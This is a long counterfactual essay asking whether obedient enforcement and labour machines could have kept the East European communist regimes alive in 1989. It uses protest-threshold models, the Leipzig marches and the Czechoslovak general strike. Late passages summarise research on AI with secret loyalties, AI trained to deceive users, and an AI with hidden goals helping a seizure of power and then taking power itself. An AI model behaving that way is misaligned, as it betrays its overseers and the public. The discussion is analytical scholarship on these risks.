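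A change in expectations fits the speed of the collapse better than moral decay does, because expectations can change in a week. Chirot himself points out that corruption and tyranny had existed for decades and so cannot explain why the regimes fell in 1989. East German Interior Minister Dickel's outburst against the "scoundrels" in late October does not suggest that he had lost faith in his cause. In East Germany the leaders' expectations probably did more than their doubts to stop them using force, though in Poland and Hungary the doubts had come first.

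### Parties born in revolution

Comparing regimes by their origins avoids some of the circularity, because a researcher can classify how a party began without knowing how it ended. Levitsky and Way (2022) argue in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that regimes born in violent social revolution are unusually hard to overthrow. They count a regime as revolutionary only if a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old order by force, the old state broke down, and the new rulers began transforming society. They find 20 such regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900.

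Of the revolutionary regimes, 71 percent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the non-revolutionary ones. Revolutionary regimes broke down at about a fifth of the yearly rate of the others. According to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, the average revolutionary autocracy lasted nearly 40 years and the average non-revolutionary one 15.

Levitsky and Way attribute this durability to the wars that revolutions provoke. Attempts to remake a society make enemies at home and abroad, and the fighting destroys some new regimes early. The survivors emerge with a united leadership, a strong and loyal security force, and few rival organisations. Automated enforcement would supply only the loyal force. The East European parties mostly had such a force already in 1989, and outside Poland they had destroyed nearly all their rivals. They lacked a leadership that stayed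 united in a crisis. Colleagues overthrew Honecker and Zhivkov, and the whole Czechoslovak Presidium resigned.

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, checked whether other differences between regimes could explain the pattern. Their estimates imply that revolutionary regimes had a yearly risk of breakdown about 74 percent lower than other regimes with similar income, growth, population and oil wealth. The gap shrinks to about 61 percent when they also account for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman dominated the regime. Coup attempts were about 43 percent less likely in revolutionary regimes, which supports the claim that revolutionary elites stick together.

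The result depends on a few famous cases. When Lachapelle and colleagues leave out the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria) and allow for regime type, the reduction in risk shrinks to about 29 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The test is harsh because it removes the cases that fit the theory best. But with only 20 revolutionary regimes, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

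None of the six governments that fell in 1989 is on the list. The Soviet army had brought their parties to power or protected them while they took it, so most of their leaders had not won a war of their own. Yet these regimes lasted about forty years, as long as the average revolutionary regime. Lachapelle and colleagues find weak evidence that communist regimes installed by a foreign power had less than half the yearly breakdown risk of comparable regimes. The obvious explanation is Soviet protection, which could keep a divided party in office for decades, but all the parties that depended on it lost that protection at the same time.

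Revolutionary origins did not guarantee survival either. Outside Africa, the list contains six communist states that still existed in 1989. China, Vietnam and Cuba survived the following years, while the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Albania did not. Veterans of the revolution still led the three survivors. The founders of the other three were dead, Tito since 1980 and Albania's Enver Hoxha since 1985. The ChinaFile essay similarly contrasts Gorbachev, who was born after the Russian revolution, with Deng, who had served as a political commissar in a victorious army and would not hand over his life's work to students. Six cases are too few to prove that the age of a revolution matters, but leaders who fought for power may be more willing to kill for it than leaders who were promoted into it.

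### Cuba and North Korea after 1989

Cuba and North Korea faced the shocks that supposedly brought down Eastern Europe's regimes, and in some ways worse ones. Both had depended on Soviet trade and aid, which they had lost by 1991. Cuba's output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. In August 1994, police and government supporters suppressed a riot on the Havana seafront, and Fidel Castro then let about 35,000 people leave on rafts. In North Korea, a famine in the mid-1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. Kim Il-sung, who had ruled since the 1940s, died in July 1994, and the party and army accepted his son as his successor. Both regimes were still in power on 1 January 1995, the second test date, and relied on human enforcers.

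So the combination of losing a patron and suffering a severe fall in income was not enough to bring down a communist government. East Germany's economic prospects in October 1989 were better than Cuba's turned out to be. Soviet withdrawal or debt can explain the collapse in Eastern Europe only in combination with something that was true there but not in Cuba or North Korea.

A united leadership with revolutionary origins could be that missing factor. Cuba fits this explanation well, but North Korea does not. Levitsky and Way write that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century was born of violent revolution, yet North Korea is not on their list of 20 revolutionary regimes. Lachapelle and colleagues count it as revolutionary only in a check on their results. Soviet troops occupied the north of Korea in 1945 and put Kim in charge, much as they put communists in charge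 in Eastern Europe. However, he had fought the Japanese as a guerrilla, and the Korean War of 1950–53 may have had the same effect on his party as a revolutionary war had on others.

North Korea is also a problem for the theory of lost belief. Chirot saw close similarities between Kim and Ceaușescu, and thought that in North Korea too the model had probably gone wrong about two decades earlier, alienating even loyal officials. If he was right, the regime has survived that alienation for a very long time.

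Isolation probably helped the regimes in Cuba and North Korea. Like East Germany, North Korea had a rich neighbour that spoke the same language, but it sealed the border and kept foreign broadcasts out. Most East Germans, by contrast, could watch West German television every evening. Automated enforcement introduced in the autumn of 1989 could not have undone forty years of East Germans comparing their lives with those in the West. Cuba and North Korea could also blame their hardship on American hostility, but the SED could hardly do the same while it was asking Bonn for loans.

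The Afghan communist government shows that money could still decide the outcome. Soviet troops had put it in power, and when they left in early 1989 most observers expected it to fall quickly. Chirot thinks its survival helped Gorbachev argue that allies could manage alone. The government had every reason to fight, and it held out for three years. It fell in April 1992, a few months after Moscow stopped its aid and an important militia changed sides. Obedient machines might have helped the government in Kabul more than any government in Eastern Europe, because its leaders wanted to fight but lost the men who fought for them.

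### Who would still want to give the order?

A ruler who relies on human enforcers needs many people to believe in him, or at least to see a future in serving him. With automated enforcement, he could clear a street even if most of his officials had lost heart. The demoralisation of the wider establishment, which Kotkin and Gross emphasise, would then matter less for keeping order, and the convictions of a few people at the top would matter more.

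In East Germany, Honecker might have been willing to use the machines, but most of his colleagues were not willing to follow him.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. Nazi Germany lost a war, but in the Soviet Union and China, the leaders who succeeded Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system and softened it. Caplan therefore sees succession as the great weakness of totalitarian government. He thinks freer and richer countries made this weakness worse, because officials could see how far behind their own countries were.

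Caplan thinks technology could help with both problems. Better surveillance would find opponents earlier. Medicine that greatly extended life would postpone the succession, and personality tests based on genetics or brain research could screen out disloyal candidates for high office. He fears a world government most, because its officials would have no better-run country to compare with their own. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more.

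His argument suggests that machines that only carry out orders would leave the main weakness in place. They would obey a reformer as readily as a hardliner, so a Gorbachev in command of them could still have dismantled the system. North Korea got through a succession without any of Caplan's technologies by keeping power in one family, but in the Soviet bloc only Romania's ruling party was set up in a way that made family succession likely.

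The problem would have arisen soon in East Germany. Honecker turned 77 in August 1989 and was seriously ill. He died in May 1994, seven months before the second test date. Even if machines had kept the SED in power until then, it would have needed a new leader as willing as Honecker to use them.

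## Would crowds have come out against machines that were certain to fire?

Machines might have kept a regime in power without firing a shot. If people had expected them to fire, they might have stayed at home, and leaders who were reluctant to order a massacre would never have had to decide whether to order one. Whether this would have worked depends on how people decide whether to join a protest, especially on how much they are influenced by what they expect others to do.

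### How one person can start a revolution

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), published that April, presents a theory of surprise revolutions. Six occurred in Eastern Europe a few months later. In Kuran's model, everybody has a private opinion of the government and may express a different one in public. Supporting the government in public brings rewards and avoids punishment, but people who privately dislike it suffer for pretending. Kuran calls this pretence "preference falsification". People join the opposition when the benefits of siding with it, including the relief of being honest, outweigh what the government can offer. They don't join to change the outcome, because one person's influence is negligible. The benefits of joining grow as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which he or she stops pretending.

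A town of ten people illustrates this. Each person has a made-up number, which is how many others they must see on the street before joining them.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten people | Who protests |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet town | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One person |
| One person slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
| Protest more dangerous for everybody | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Nobody |

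In the quiet town, one person goes out alone and nobody follows, because the next boldest people want to see two others on the street first. In the other town, one of them needs to see only one person, so he joins, the two of them bring out a third, and so on until all ten are on the street. An observer would have noticed almost no difference between the towns the day before. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this theory to 1989 to explain why the revolutions surprised even the people who made them. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible.

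Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so a threshold theory can describe almost any sudden change after it has happened. Macy and Evtushenko list related explanations for audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings as well as for the Leipzig marches. Kuran accepts part of this criticism, since he predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people.

### Raising the cost for everybody

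In the last row of the table, each person needs one more companion than in the row above. This small change prevents the revolution because nobody is willing to go first.

The timing of the change matters too. Suppose the ten people in a bolder town have thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. If each threshold rises by one before anyone has gone out, all ten stay home. If the thresholds rise when all ten are already on the street, everyone stays there, because each person can see nine others and even the most cautious needs only six. Machines that arrived in August 1989 could therefore have prevented a crowd that they might not have frightened away if they had arrived in late October.

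Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) describes another ten-person model, this one with probabilities. The regime falls if at least three of the ten revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of revolting that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. People revolt if their chance of being the decisive third rebel is greater than their cost. Lohmann finds three outcomes in which everyone's expectations prove correct. In one, nobody revolts because nobody expects others to. In the other two, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6 percent or about 28 percent. At 28 percent, the regime has a 57 percent chance of falling. The same ten people with the same grievances can therefore remain calm or revolt, depending on what they expect of one another.

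Machines can be added to this model as a fixed extra cost, *c*, that every rebel is certain to pay. If *p* is the probability that each person revolts, expectations are correct when

36*p*²(1 − *p*)⁷ = *p* + *c*

The left side is the chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt, which makes one more rebel decisive. With an extra penalty of 0.05, the highest solution for *p* falls from 0.28 to 0.25, and the regime's chance of falling drops from 57 to 47 percent. In this model, revolt declines gradually as the extra penalty rises, until the penalty passes about 0.11, when the equation has no solution and nobody revolts. This threshold is only about a ninth of what each person would gain from the regime's fall, and being shot is far worse than a penalty of that size.

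Real crowds are harder to deter than this calculation suggests. Lohmann says that models like hers have trouble explaining very large protests, since one marcher among tens of thousands is almost never decisive. The people who marched in Leipzig must have had other reasons. In Kuran's model, some people find it so painful to hide their views that they will protest alone. The young men who sang near the cathedral in Timișoara, a day after soldiers had fired on crowds there, were apparently like this.

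### Safety in numbers

The illustrative odds used earlier were a 30 percent chance of an order to fire and a 60 percent chance that human enforcers would obey it. At those odds, a crowd would face an 18 percent chance of attack by human enforcers and a 30 percent chance of attack by machines, which always obey. If an attack killed 500 people in a crowd of 70,000, each marcher's risk of death would be about 1 in 780 with human enforcers, 1 in 470 with machines, and 1 in 140 with machines and a certain order. Making the order certain would therefore raise the risk more than making obedience certain.

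The size of the crowd matters even more in this example. The same attack on a crowd of 1,000 would kill half the people in it. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models this "safety in numbers". In the model, punishment stops deterring people once a protest is large enough, so the government has to act before then, but it has an incentive to wait as long as punishment would still deter. If protesters cannot see how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep them uncertain, and can then wait past the point where punishment deters them.

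A government with enough machines could punish a crowd of any size, so it would not have to worry about missing that moment. But it would need either far more machines than Leipzig had policemen or a willingness to kill without limit. People would have feared unlimited killing only if they believed the SED would order it. Many who marched that evening did fear a massacre. They may have gone partly because they hoped the men would hold their fire, and they could not have hoped for that from machines.

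### The Monday marches in Leipzig

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which she grouped into five cycles. She drew on newspapers, published chronicles and opinion polls, and used participants' diaries and accounts to judge when people thought marching was most dangerous. The first cycle covered the thirteen Mondays from 25 September to 18 December 1989.

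The turnout figures below combine her peak figure with estimates from other sources. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* gives the figure for 4 September, before her series begins. For 2 October, *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* gives 25,000 people, somewhat more than the Leipzig museum's count.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | about 1,200 |
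| 2 October | 20,000 to 25,000 |
| 9 October | about 70,000 |
| 16 October | 100,000 to 120,000 |
| 23 October | up to 320,000 |
| 30 October | more than 300,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 (the peak, according to Lohmann) |

Lohmann argues that the marches were an "informational cascade". East Germans knew their own complaints but could not tell how widely others shared them. Each march made some of this information public, and once enough of it was known, the regime could not last. In her account, later marches shrank because they revealed less that was new. The decline fits her argument better than it fits Kuran's thresholds alone, under which the marches would probably have kept growing because marching had become much safer. But people may also have stopped marching because they had got most of what they wanted.

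In a theory of this kind, a march has the greatest effect when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates, because everybody already knows what committed dissidents think. Machines would have kept the moderates at home, and a march by a few hundred brave people would have revealed little about anyone else. But an empty street would not have shown that people were content, since everyone would have known that they were afraid of the machines. East Germans also had other signs of one another's discontent. Tens of thousands were leaving the country, and by mid-October 25,000 people had signed in support of New Forum, an opposition group, according to the Los Angeles Times.

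Survey evidence gives another reason to expect smaller crowds. Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, questioned 1,300 Leipzig residents late in 1990 and found that political discontent had brought people out more than economic discontent had. Many also said they had believed their own participation made a difference. Machines that nobody could persuade or outlast would have weakened that belief. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts they would have answered the same way after a defeat.

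### Policemen who watch one another

Enforcers face a similar problem. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu (2017) argue that once opposition is strong enough, repression becomes a coordination game, in which each enforcer's best choice depends on what the others do. Enforcers who expect their colleagues to disobey an order to repress are likely to disobey it too, and leaders who expect this are less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu add this to two more familiar restraints, fear of punishment and moral objections to violence.

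Suppose ten policemen face a crowd, and at least seven of them must fire to clear the square. If seven or more fire, the regime survives and punishes anyone who refused. If fewer fire, it falls and its successors put those who fired on trial. Each policeman is therefore safer doing what he expects the others to do. The same ten men, with the same weapons, pay and convictions, could clear the square or bring down the government, depending on what they expect of one another. General Stănculescu faced the same kind of choice at the top of an army, between two firing squads.

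Automation removes this problem because a machine obeys regardless of what the machine beside it does. Replacing only part of the force could make the remaining human enforcers obey too, provided the machines could win without them. If seven of the ten enforcers were machines, the three remaining policemen would know that the machines would clear the square even if they refused to help, and that refusing would only get them punished.

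Officials also hide their views from one another. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, finds that expectations about what others would do influenced members of the Romanian regime as well as protesters. In late November 1989 a party congress unanimously re-elected Ceaușescu, but a month later hardly any party officials defended him.

Dragu and Lupu's argument implies that leaders who expect refusal may never give the order, so no refusal is recorded. The lack of recorded mutinies in Prague or Sofia therefore does not show that enforcers were reliable. Records of the leaders' reasoning are more useful, and those from Prague, such as Adamec's speech, mostly suggest that the leaders expected obedience.

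### When violence makes a movement grow

Violence can also bring people onto the streets. The Leipzig crowd roughly tripled in the week after the police beatings of 2 October, and the beating in Prague had a similar effect. In December 2013, about 70 percent of more than a thousand protesters polled on Kyiv's Independence Square gave a recent police attack on demonstrators as a main reason for coming. Six months earlier, about half of more than 4,400 people polled at the Gezi Park protests in Istanbul said they had joined after seeing the government's repression.

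These surveys cannot show how violence affected people overall, because the pollsters questioned only those who came and missed anyone the violence had frightened into staying at home. The police had also used limited force and then left enough room for a larger crowd to gather. We can therefore learn little from the results about repression that is certain, lethal and sustained until the streets are empty.

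East Germany's uprising of June 1953 is a closer comparison. About 500,000 people took part, by Lohmann's figures, and after its violent suppression the country had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Officials admitted to 25 deaths, but files opened after reunification suggest that hundreds may have died. The suppression deterred people for so long partly because the Soviet tanks used in it could return. Machines might have posed the same lasting threat after Moscow stopped threatening to intervene.

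The army's success in Beijing and martial law in Poland also suggest that sustained force shrinks a movement when protesters have no safe place to regroup. Timișoara is a partial exception because the crowds there kept growing after the killings. Machines that kept firing might have emptied the square, but nobody has data on how a city's residents would respond to them.

In *The Authoritarian Wager* (2019), Slantchev and Matush study why rulers sometimes permit protests that their police could prevent. In their model, rulers who can suppress all political activity do so, while those with only moderate power to repress may allow open opposition. Machines would move a government towards total suppression. On this reasoning, Poland's generals might have been less willing to negotiate in 1988 if they had possessed machines, though they would still have had their debts.

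### Watching people instead of shooting them

A government can also try to stop protests before they form by finding the organisers. The Stasi watched the East German opposition closely in 1989 but failed to stop it. Dale, in *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’*, quotes a Stasi report from the Potsdam area that lists how people were spreading opposition appeals, from shop windows and wall newspapers to word of mouth, and notes that they met no significant resistance. New Forum printed its founders' addresses on its leaflets, and on one day 190 people visited the Berlin flat of one of them, Bärbel Bohley. The Stasi would have learned little about such people from face-recognition cameras that it could not read on a leaflet.

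Arresting the leaders might not have stopped the marches either. The main representatives of Leipzig's opposition groups met on 24 September and arranged their next meeting for 22 October, by which time Honecker had fallen. People already knew when and where to gather because of the Monday prayers, and a Stasi general complained that nobody needed to organise the prayers any longer. But Dale points out that activists had spent years making the church a place for dissent, and that political groups organised most protests elsewhere in the country until October. Better surveillance followed by arrests could have done more to stop protests in those other towns, and more still if it had begun in the early 1980s.

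Ceaușescu's Romania had gone much further in preventing organised opposition. In June 1989 it had only two known independent organisations, compared with 13 in Bulgaria. Hall argues that a "myth of total control" protects such a regime because people who believe it see dissent as pointless. But officials believe the myth too and become complacent, so a spontaneous protest can take them by surprise. Automated surveillance would have made this belief more accurate, but officials would probably also have been more tempted to rely on it.

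Surveillance could have been most useful after a march. Machines could have identified everyone who took part, and the state could then have dismissed them from their jobs or universities one at a time over the following months. Marchers would have lost their safety in numbers without anyone being killed. If people had known this in September, many moderates would probably have stayed at home. But once 70,000 had marched, punishing them all would have meant punishing about one in seven inhabitants of Leipzig, including many workers the city could not replace.

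## Who would have commanded the machines, and what could they not have done?

The machines imagined so far obey the party leadership in office, but between 17 October and 24 November 1989 the leaders of East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia all lost their posts. Machines that never refuse an order still need a rule for deciding whose orders to follow. Depending on that rule, they would have protected Honecker from his colleagues or obeyed the man who replaced him. If Moscow had supplied the machines, it might have kept them from acting at all.

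### Machines that obeyed one man

If the machines had obeyed Honecker personally, the Politburo could not have removed him by a vote alone. He could have refused to go and ordered the machines to arrest his colleagues, an order that human guards might have hesitated to carry out. Zhivkov's opponents in Bulgaria won over the defence minister before they acted, but his support would not have helped them if the machines had not obeyed him.

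Machines that obeyed only Honecker could also have changed what happened in Leipzig on 9 October. Hackenberg, Straßenburg and Dickel called off the attack while Honecker was out of reach, but they could not have called off these machines. Honecker had told the party to prevent unrest from the outset, so the machines would either have tried to break up the march or have waited for him to come to the telephone. This is one of the few ways obedience alone could have caused a clash that evening, though 8,000 machines with riot equipment might still have failed to move 70,000 people.

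No one person can direct thousands of machines in a dozen cities, so a leader would have had to share command with ministers and district chiefs while keeping the right to overrule them. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in a future army that trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so that in some situations the robots would carry out illegal orders. A communist party would have faced the same problem with its own rules, which let the Central Committee dismiss the leader.

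Honecker's colleagues would have had good reason to oppose machines that answered to him alone. Ceaușescu, who had put relatives in high positions, is the only one of the six leaders who could probably have insisted on such control.

A hidden arrangement would have been harder to oppose. Davidson and colleagues say an AI system has a "secret loyalty" when it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. They think inspectors could easily miss this if the builders had much better technology. In East Germany the Stasi would probably have inspected the machines, and by 16 October its head, Mielke, was confiding in Krenz.

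### Machines that obeyed the office

Machines that obeyed whoever led the party would have passed from Honecker to Krenz and from Zhivkov to Mladenov. The old leader would have had no force of his own once he was voted out, but until then he could have used the machines against his rivals, so the rivals would have had to act quickly and in secret.

The Czechoslovak party already had a human force of roughly this kind, the People's Militia. The leadership controlled it directly, unlike the army, according to Green's thesis *The Czechoslovak Communist Party's Revolution, 1986-1990* (2014), which is based on local and national party archives. On 20 November the Presidium asked regional officials to send militiamen to Prague, about 5,000 by Jakeš's later account. It is not clear what they were supposed to do there. Officials in Tábor, which sent 74 men, told party members that the militia would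 only guard important sites. Jakeš remembered planning a show of strength like the one that had helped the party take power in February 1948.

Party officials in Prague objected to the order, and Jakeš wavered, telling units already on the road to keep going and the rest to stay at home. Within a day, according to Green, regional militia chiefs learned by telephone that their men would only "complicate the situation". The chronology by Precan and Paton gives a later date, 22 November, but in both accounts the leadership itself called off the militia. Machines would have obeyed both the order to go to Prague and the order to return.

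### Machines supplied by Moscow

In the scenario used so far, the machines come from outside the bloc and no foreign power can switch them off. If they had come through the Warsaw Pact instead, Moscow would have had some control over them, and how much would have depended on whether it treated them as ordinary weapons.

According to the CIA's *Wartime Statues*, the Warsaw Pact's peacetime statute of 1969 set up a headquarters in Moscow, with East European deputy defence ministers as deputy commanders, but did not mention command in wartime. A separate statute covering wartime command followed in 1980. The CIA's *Ratification of the Wartime Statute on the Warsaw Pact* (1980) includes the decision of 30 April 1980 that made Brezhnev wartime commander of the allied forces.

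No war broke out in 1989, so the wartime statute never took effect. It also concerned armies, whereas machines for use against crowds would more likely have gone to the riot police or the party militia. National governments ran these forces and sometimes equipped them independently, as when Czechoslovakia bought protective gear from the United States.

Moscow had more influence over the supply of weapons. The CIA's *Background Information* (1983) describes a five-year planning process in which the Soviet Union proposed armaments, the member states responded, and the alliance's command made recommendations for each army. The allies also made some equipment themselves. Czechoslovakia, for example, built armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns to its own designs, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. But machines able to replace riot police would have been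 much harder to develop than armoured carriers, so most of the allies would probably have had to get them from Moscow.

Whoever held the office of party leader would therefore most likely have commanded the machines, through his interior or defence minister, and depended on the Soviet Union for parts and software. This is an inference from how the bloc handled other weapons. Moscow might have kept tighter control over machines it considered especially dangerous. It gave its allies missiles that could carry nuclear warheads but kept the warheads itself, and Kramer notes that in the alliance's early years it also put their strategic air defences under Soviet command.

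If the machines had needed a Soviet code to start, Gorbachev could have stopped them by withholding it. He had decided not to send troops into Eastern Europe, and refusing a code would have been much easier for him than using soldiers to disarm an ally. If Moscow had controlled only the spare parts, withholding them would have taken months to disable the machines, too long to save a crowd already in the streets.

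Soviet consent would then have been strictly necessary. In the earlier worked example, whose figures are illustrative, a regime with obedient machines had a 30 percent chance of surviving to 1 January 1990 if Moscow could not prevent the use of force, but only 6 percent if it could. Under Brezhnev, a Soviet switch might instead have let Moscow send the machines into Polish factories in 1981 without relying on Jaruzelski.

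### The general strike of 27 November

Even a leader with full control of his machines would have needed people to run the trains, mines and power stations. In Czechoslovakia they stopped work for two hours at noon on Monday, 27 November. Civic Forum (1989) had called on citizens four days earlier to strike in support of its demands. About 75 percent of the workforce reportedly took part (Willoughby, 2019, *Wednesday 30th anniversary of general strike during Velvet Revolution*). A commentary published with the U.S. Embassy in Prague's *Prague Embassy cable, November 21 Morning Demonstration At Wenceslas Square* (1989) gives a range of half to three-quarters of adults, but this refers to people who supported the strike rather than those who took part.

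The strike closed the Škoda works in Pilsen and the ČKD and Tatra engineering plants in Prague, and halted flights at Prague's airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechs Strike and Issue Ultimatum* (1989). Taxi drivers circled the Central Committee building, honking their horns.

The strike itself stopped little work. If three-quarters of the workforce lost two hours of an eight-hour day, the country lost less than a fifth of one day's work, or under a thousandth of a year's. The strike mattered more as a threat, because Civic Forum said it could call another just as easily.

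The strike probably hastened a retreat that had already begun. Jakeš had resigned three days earlier, and Green finds that the party had in effect accepted Civic Forum as a negotiating partner before the strike took place. But the party leaders had been afraid of the strike. They had urged members to prevent it, and some Central Committee members had suggested a symbolic five-minute strike instead. Two days after the strike, parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution.

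The party had tried to keep the protests out of the factories. Miroslav Štěpán, its Prague secretary, told thousands of ČKD workers on 23 November that no country lets fifteen-year-olds decide when a president should resign. They shouted back that they were not children. Militiamen guarded the gates of large plants, including the Slovnaft oil refinery in Bratislava, where students hoping to talk to workers had to wait outside for the change of shift. Machines could also have kept the students away from the gates, but they could not have stopped the workers inside from striking.

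Intimidation did keep some people at work. Civic Forum's bulletins reported that people in some towns had been too frightened to join the strike, and that communists in some towns had threatened to use armed force. Green thinks that some of these threats were real, but that in at least one town opponents of the management had made up the threat. Machines outside every factory would probably have made the strike smaller, especially in towns where the opposition was weak.

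The American embassy's cable records a conversation on Wenceslas Square six days before the strike. A woman said she had heard that anyone who took part would lose their job. After a silence, somebody replied, "They can't fire all of us." The government couldn't, because it had nobody to replace the strikers.

### Can armed machines make people work well?

Armed machines could have forced people to turn up for work, but martial law in Poland had shown that force works best on output a supervisor can count, such as coal. The machines could not have caught an electrician who was taking all day over a simple fault unless another electrician was willing to inform on him.

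In November 1989 the Czechoslovak party could not count on factory managers either. In one factory, employees spent days asking the communist director what the party planned to do, until he left on a business trip. At the Svit shoe factory in Gottwaldov (now Zlín), the communist managers joined the strike so enthusiastically that some workers decided to stay at their posts. Machines guarding such a factory would have taken orders from managers who were on strike.

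Better surveillance could have helped by recording who worked slowly or spoiled materials. This would have let managers measure more kinds of work, but they would still have had to know what good work looked like and want it done.

The same limit applied to persuasion. At the Central Committee meeting of 24 November, the defence minister, Václavík, wanted to take control of the media from journalists who no longer followed the party line. Machines could have occupied the television building and stopped the broadcasts, but they could not have made viewers believe what the party broadcast instead.

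Force could still end a particular strike. Polish riot police broke one at Nowa Huta in May 1988, but new strikes followed three months later. A government that depends on people's work can punish them only so much before it starts to lose that work.

### Replacing the workers too

Some writers on AI expect this limit to disappear. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler who had staged a coup might be able to ignore strikes and civil disobedience by replacing the people involved with AI, and that he could also replace those who had helped him to power. They mean AI that can do physical as well as mental work, and they cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about 18 dollars an hour in 2025 and could fall below one dollar with mass production. An AI system could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker.

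Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about trade unions, which would lose their leverage if employers had an alternative to human workers. They extend it to the relationship between a state and its citizens. States have needed people for work, taxes and military service, and in their view this need has pushed governments to educate their populations and give them rights. They say this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies. A state that relied on AI instead would have less reason to make such concessions and could take rights back more easily.

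Both groups compare this future with countries that depend on oil. A government with oil revenue does not have to tax its people heavily and tends to become less accountable to them. Davidson and colleagues, citing Luke Drago's 2025 essay on the "intelligence curse", expect a similar effect if governments can raise huge sums by taxing AI companies.

Communist governments got most of their revenue from the enterprises they owned, so their citizens had little power as taxpayers. They had far more as workers, because the enterprises could not run without them. East Germany also had cheap Soviet fuel and payments from Bonn, which, like oil money, did not depend on its own workers. But the foreign governments that provided them could ask for something in return. A workforce of machines might have freed the ruling SED from that pressure too, since its output could have earned the hard currency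 to repay the country's loans.

It would have earned hard currency only if it made things that foreigners wanted, and a suggestion by the historian Yuval Noah Harari is relevant here. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an article in The Atlantic, Harari (2018) describes democracies and dictatorships as different ways of processing information. In the twentieth century nobody could process enough information in one place to run a country well, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. He argues that AI might shift the advantage to dictatorships, because machine learning improves with more data and a dictatorship can put everyone's data into a single system.

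If Harari is right, AI could have helped with the weakness of central planning as well as the shortage of willing workers. A planning system that measured output directly would have depended less on officials who sent false good news to their superiors. But some of East Germany's worst decisions had little to do with missing information. The Politburo dropped the price increases of 1979 because it feared riots.

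### Can a ruler rely on machine loyalty?

Harari thinks people should fear AI because it will probably always obey its masters. Veitch (2025), a legal theorist in Hong Kong, argues nearly the opposite in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. In Veitch's view, autonomous AI is becoming a power to which the distinction between legal and illegal does not apply, and this will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern through fear and devotion. They can threaten a disloyal officer with prison or appeal to his sense of honour, but an AI agent has no body to lock up and no feelings for the party. It could only simulate loyalty, which Veitch does not count as loyalty.

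This objection is weak against machines that only carry out orders. Rulers use punishment and patriotism because soldiers have wishes of their own. The SM-70 mines on the East German border went off whenever somebody pulled the wire, which did not depend on loyalty to the SED. Fear and devotion also failed to keep the Romanian army loyal once its commanders thought Ceaușescu was finished.

Veitch's argument is stronger against AI that could run an economy. A system that replaces managers and engineers has to set intermediate goals, solve problems nobody foresaw and act without asking permission each time. The more of this it does, the less its owner can check. Veitch offers no experiments, but Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, although in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to detect. They also consider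 whether an AI with hidden goals might help somebody seize power and then take it for itself. Under the stronger claim, rulers would therefore have to trust a much less predictable machine than in the 1989 scenario.

A machine that follows orders can still make mistakes. Harari mentions a Palestinian labourer who posted "Good morning" on Facebook in 2017, beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer. Translation software rendered it as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before discovering the error. A system that watched for unrest in Leipzig would have made similar mistakes, and people who had never opposed the government would have come to hate it.

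Some militiamen in Leipzig stayed at home while others still turned out, but machines of the same type could all fail together. Davidson and colleagues warn that military systems designed by a single AI project may share the same flaws, so that one attacker could take over or disable most of them at once. A party that had dismissed its policemen and soldiers would then have had no forces to replace the machines.

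### Why automated labour affects different causes

Automated enforcement makes sure that units obey when a government faces a crowd, and it may make leaders bolder and crowds smaller. Automated labour would have affected the conditions that made the governments weak. With a productive workforce of machines, Poland would not have needed to negotiate with striking miners in August 1988. The SED could have kept its promises of housing, pensions and full shops without borrowing from the West, and Bonn would have had less to offer in return for free elections. Party officials might also have found it easier to believe in a system that delivered what it had promised.

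Automated labour would not have made East Germany fully independent of Moscow, because machines need energy and the country got its oil from the Soviet Union. Automated labour alone also would not have cleared the streets or satisfied marchers whose complaints were mainly political. To be safe from soldiers, strikers and creditors, a ruler would need machines for both labour and enforcement, which is the situation Davidson et al. and Kulveit et al. have in mind.

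The two claims also differ in timing. A government could have put a few thousand armed machines on the streets within weeks of receiving them, so they could have affected whether it survived to 1 January 1990. Replacing miners, fitters and engineers would have taken years. If machines that replaced workers had arrived in the late summer of 1989, they could have affected only survival to 1 January 1995, and only in a country where the party had got through the autumn by other means. If they had arrived in 1975, the debts and shortages of the 1980s might never have developed, in which case there would have been no crisis in 1989.

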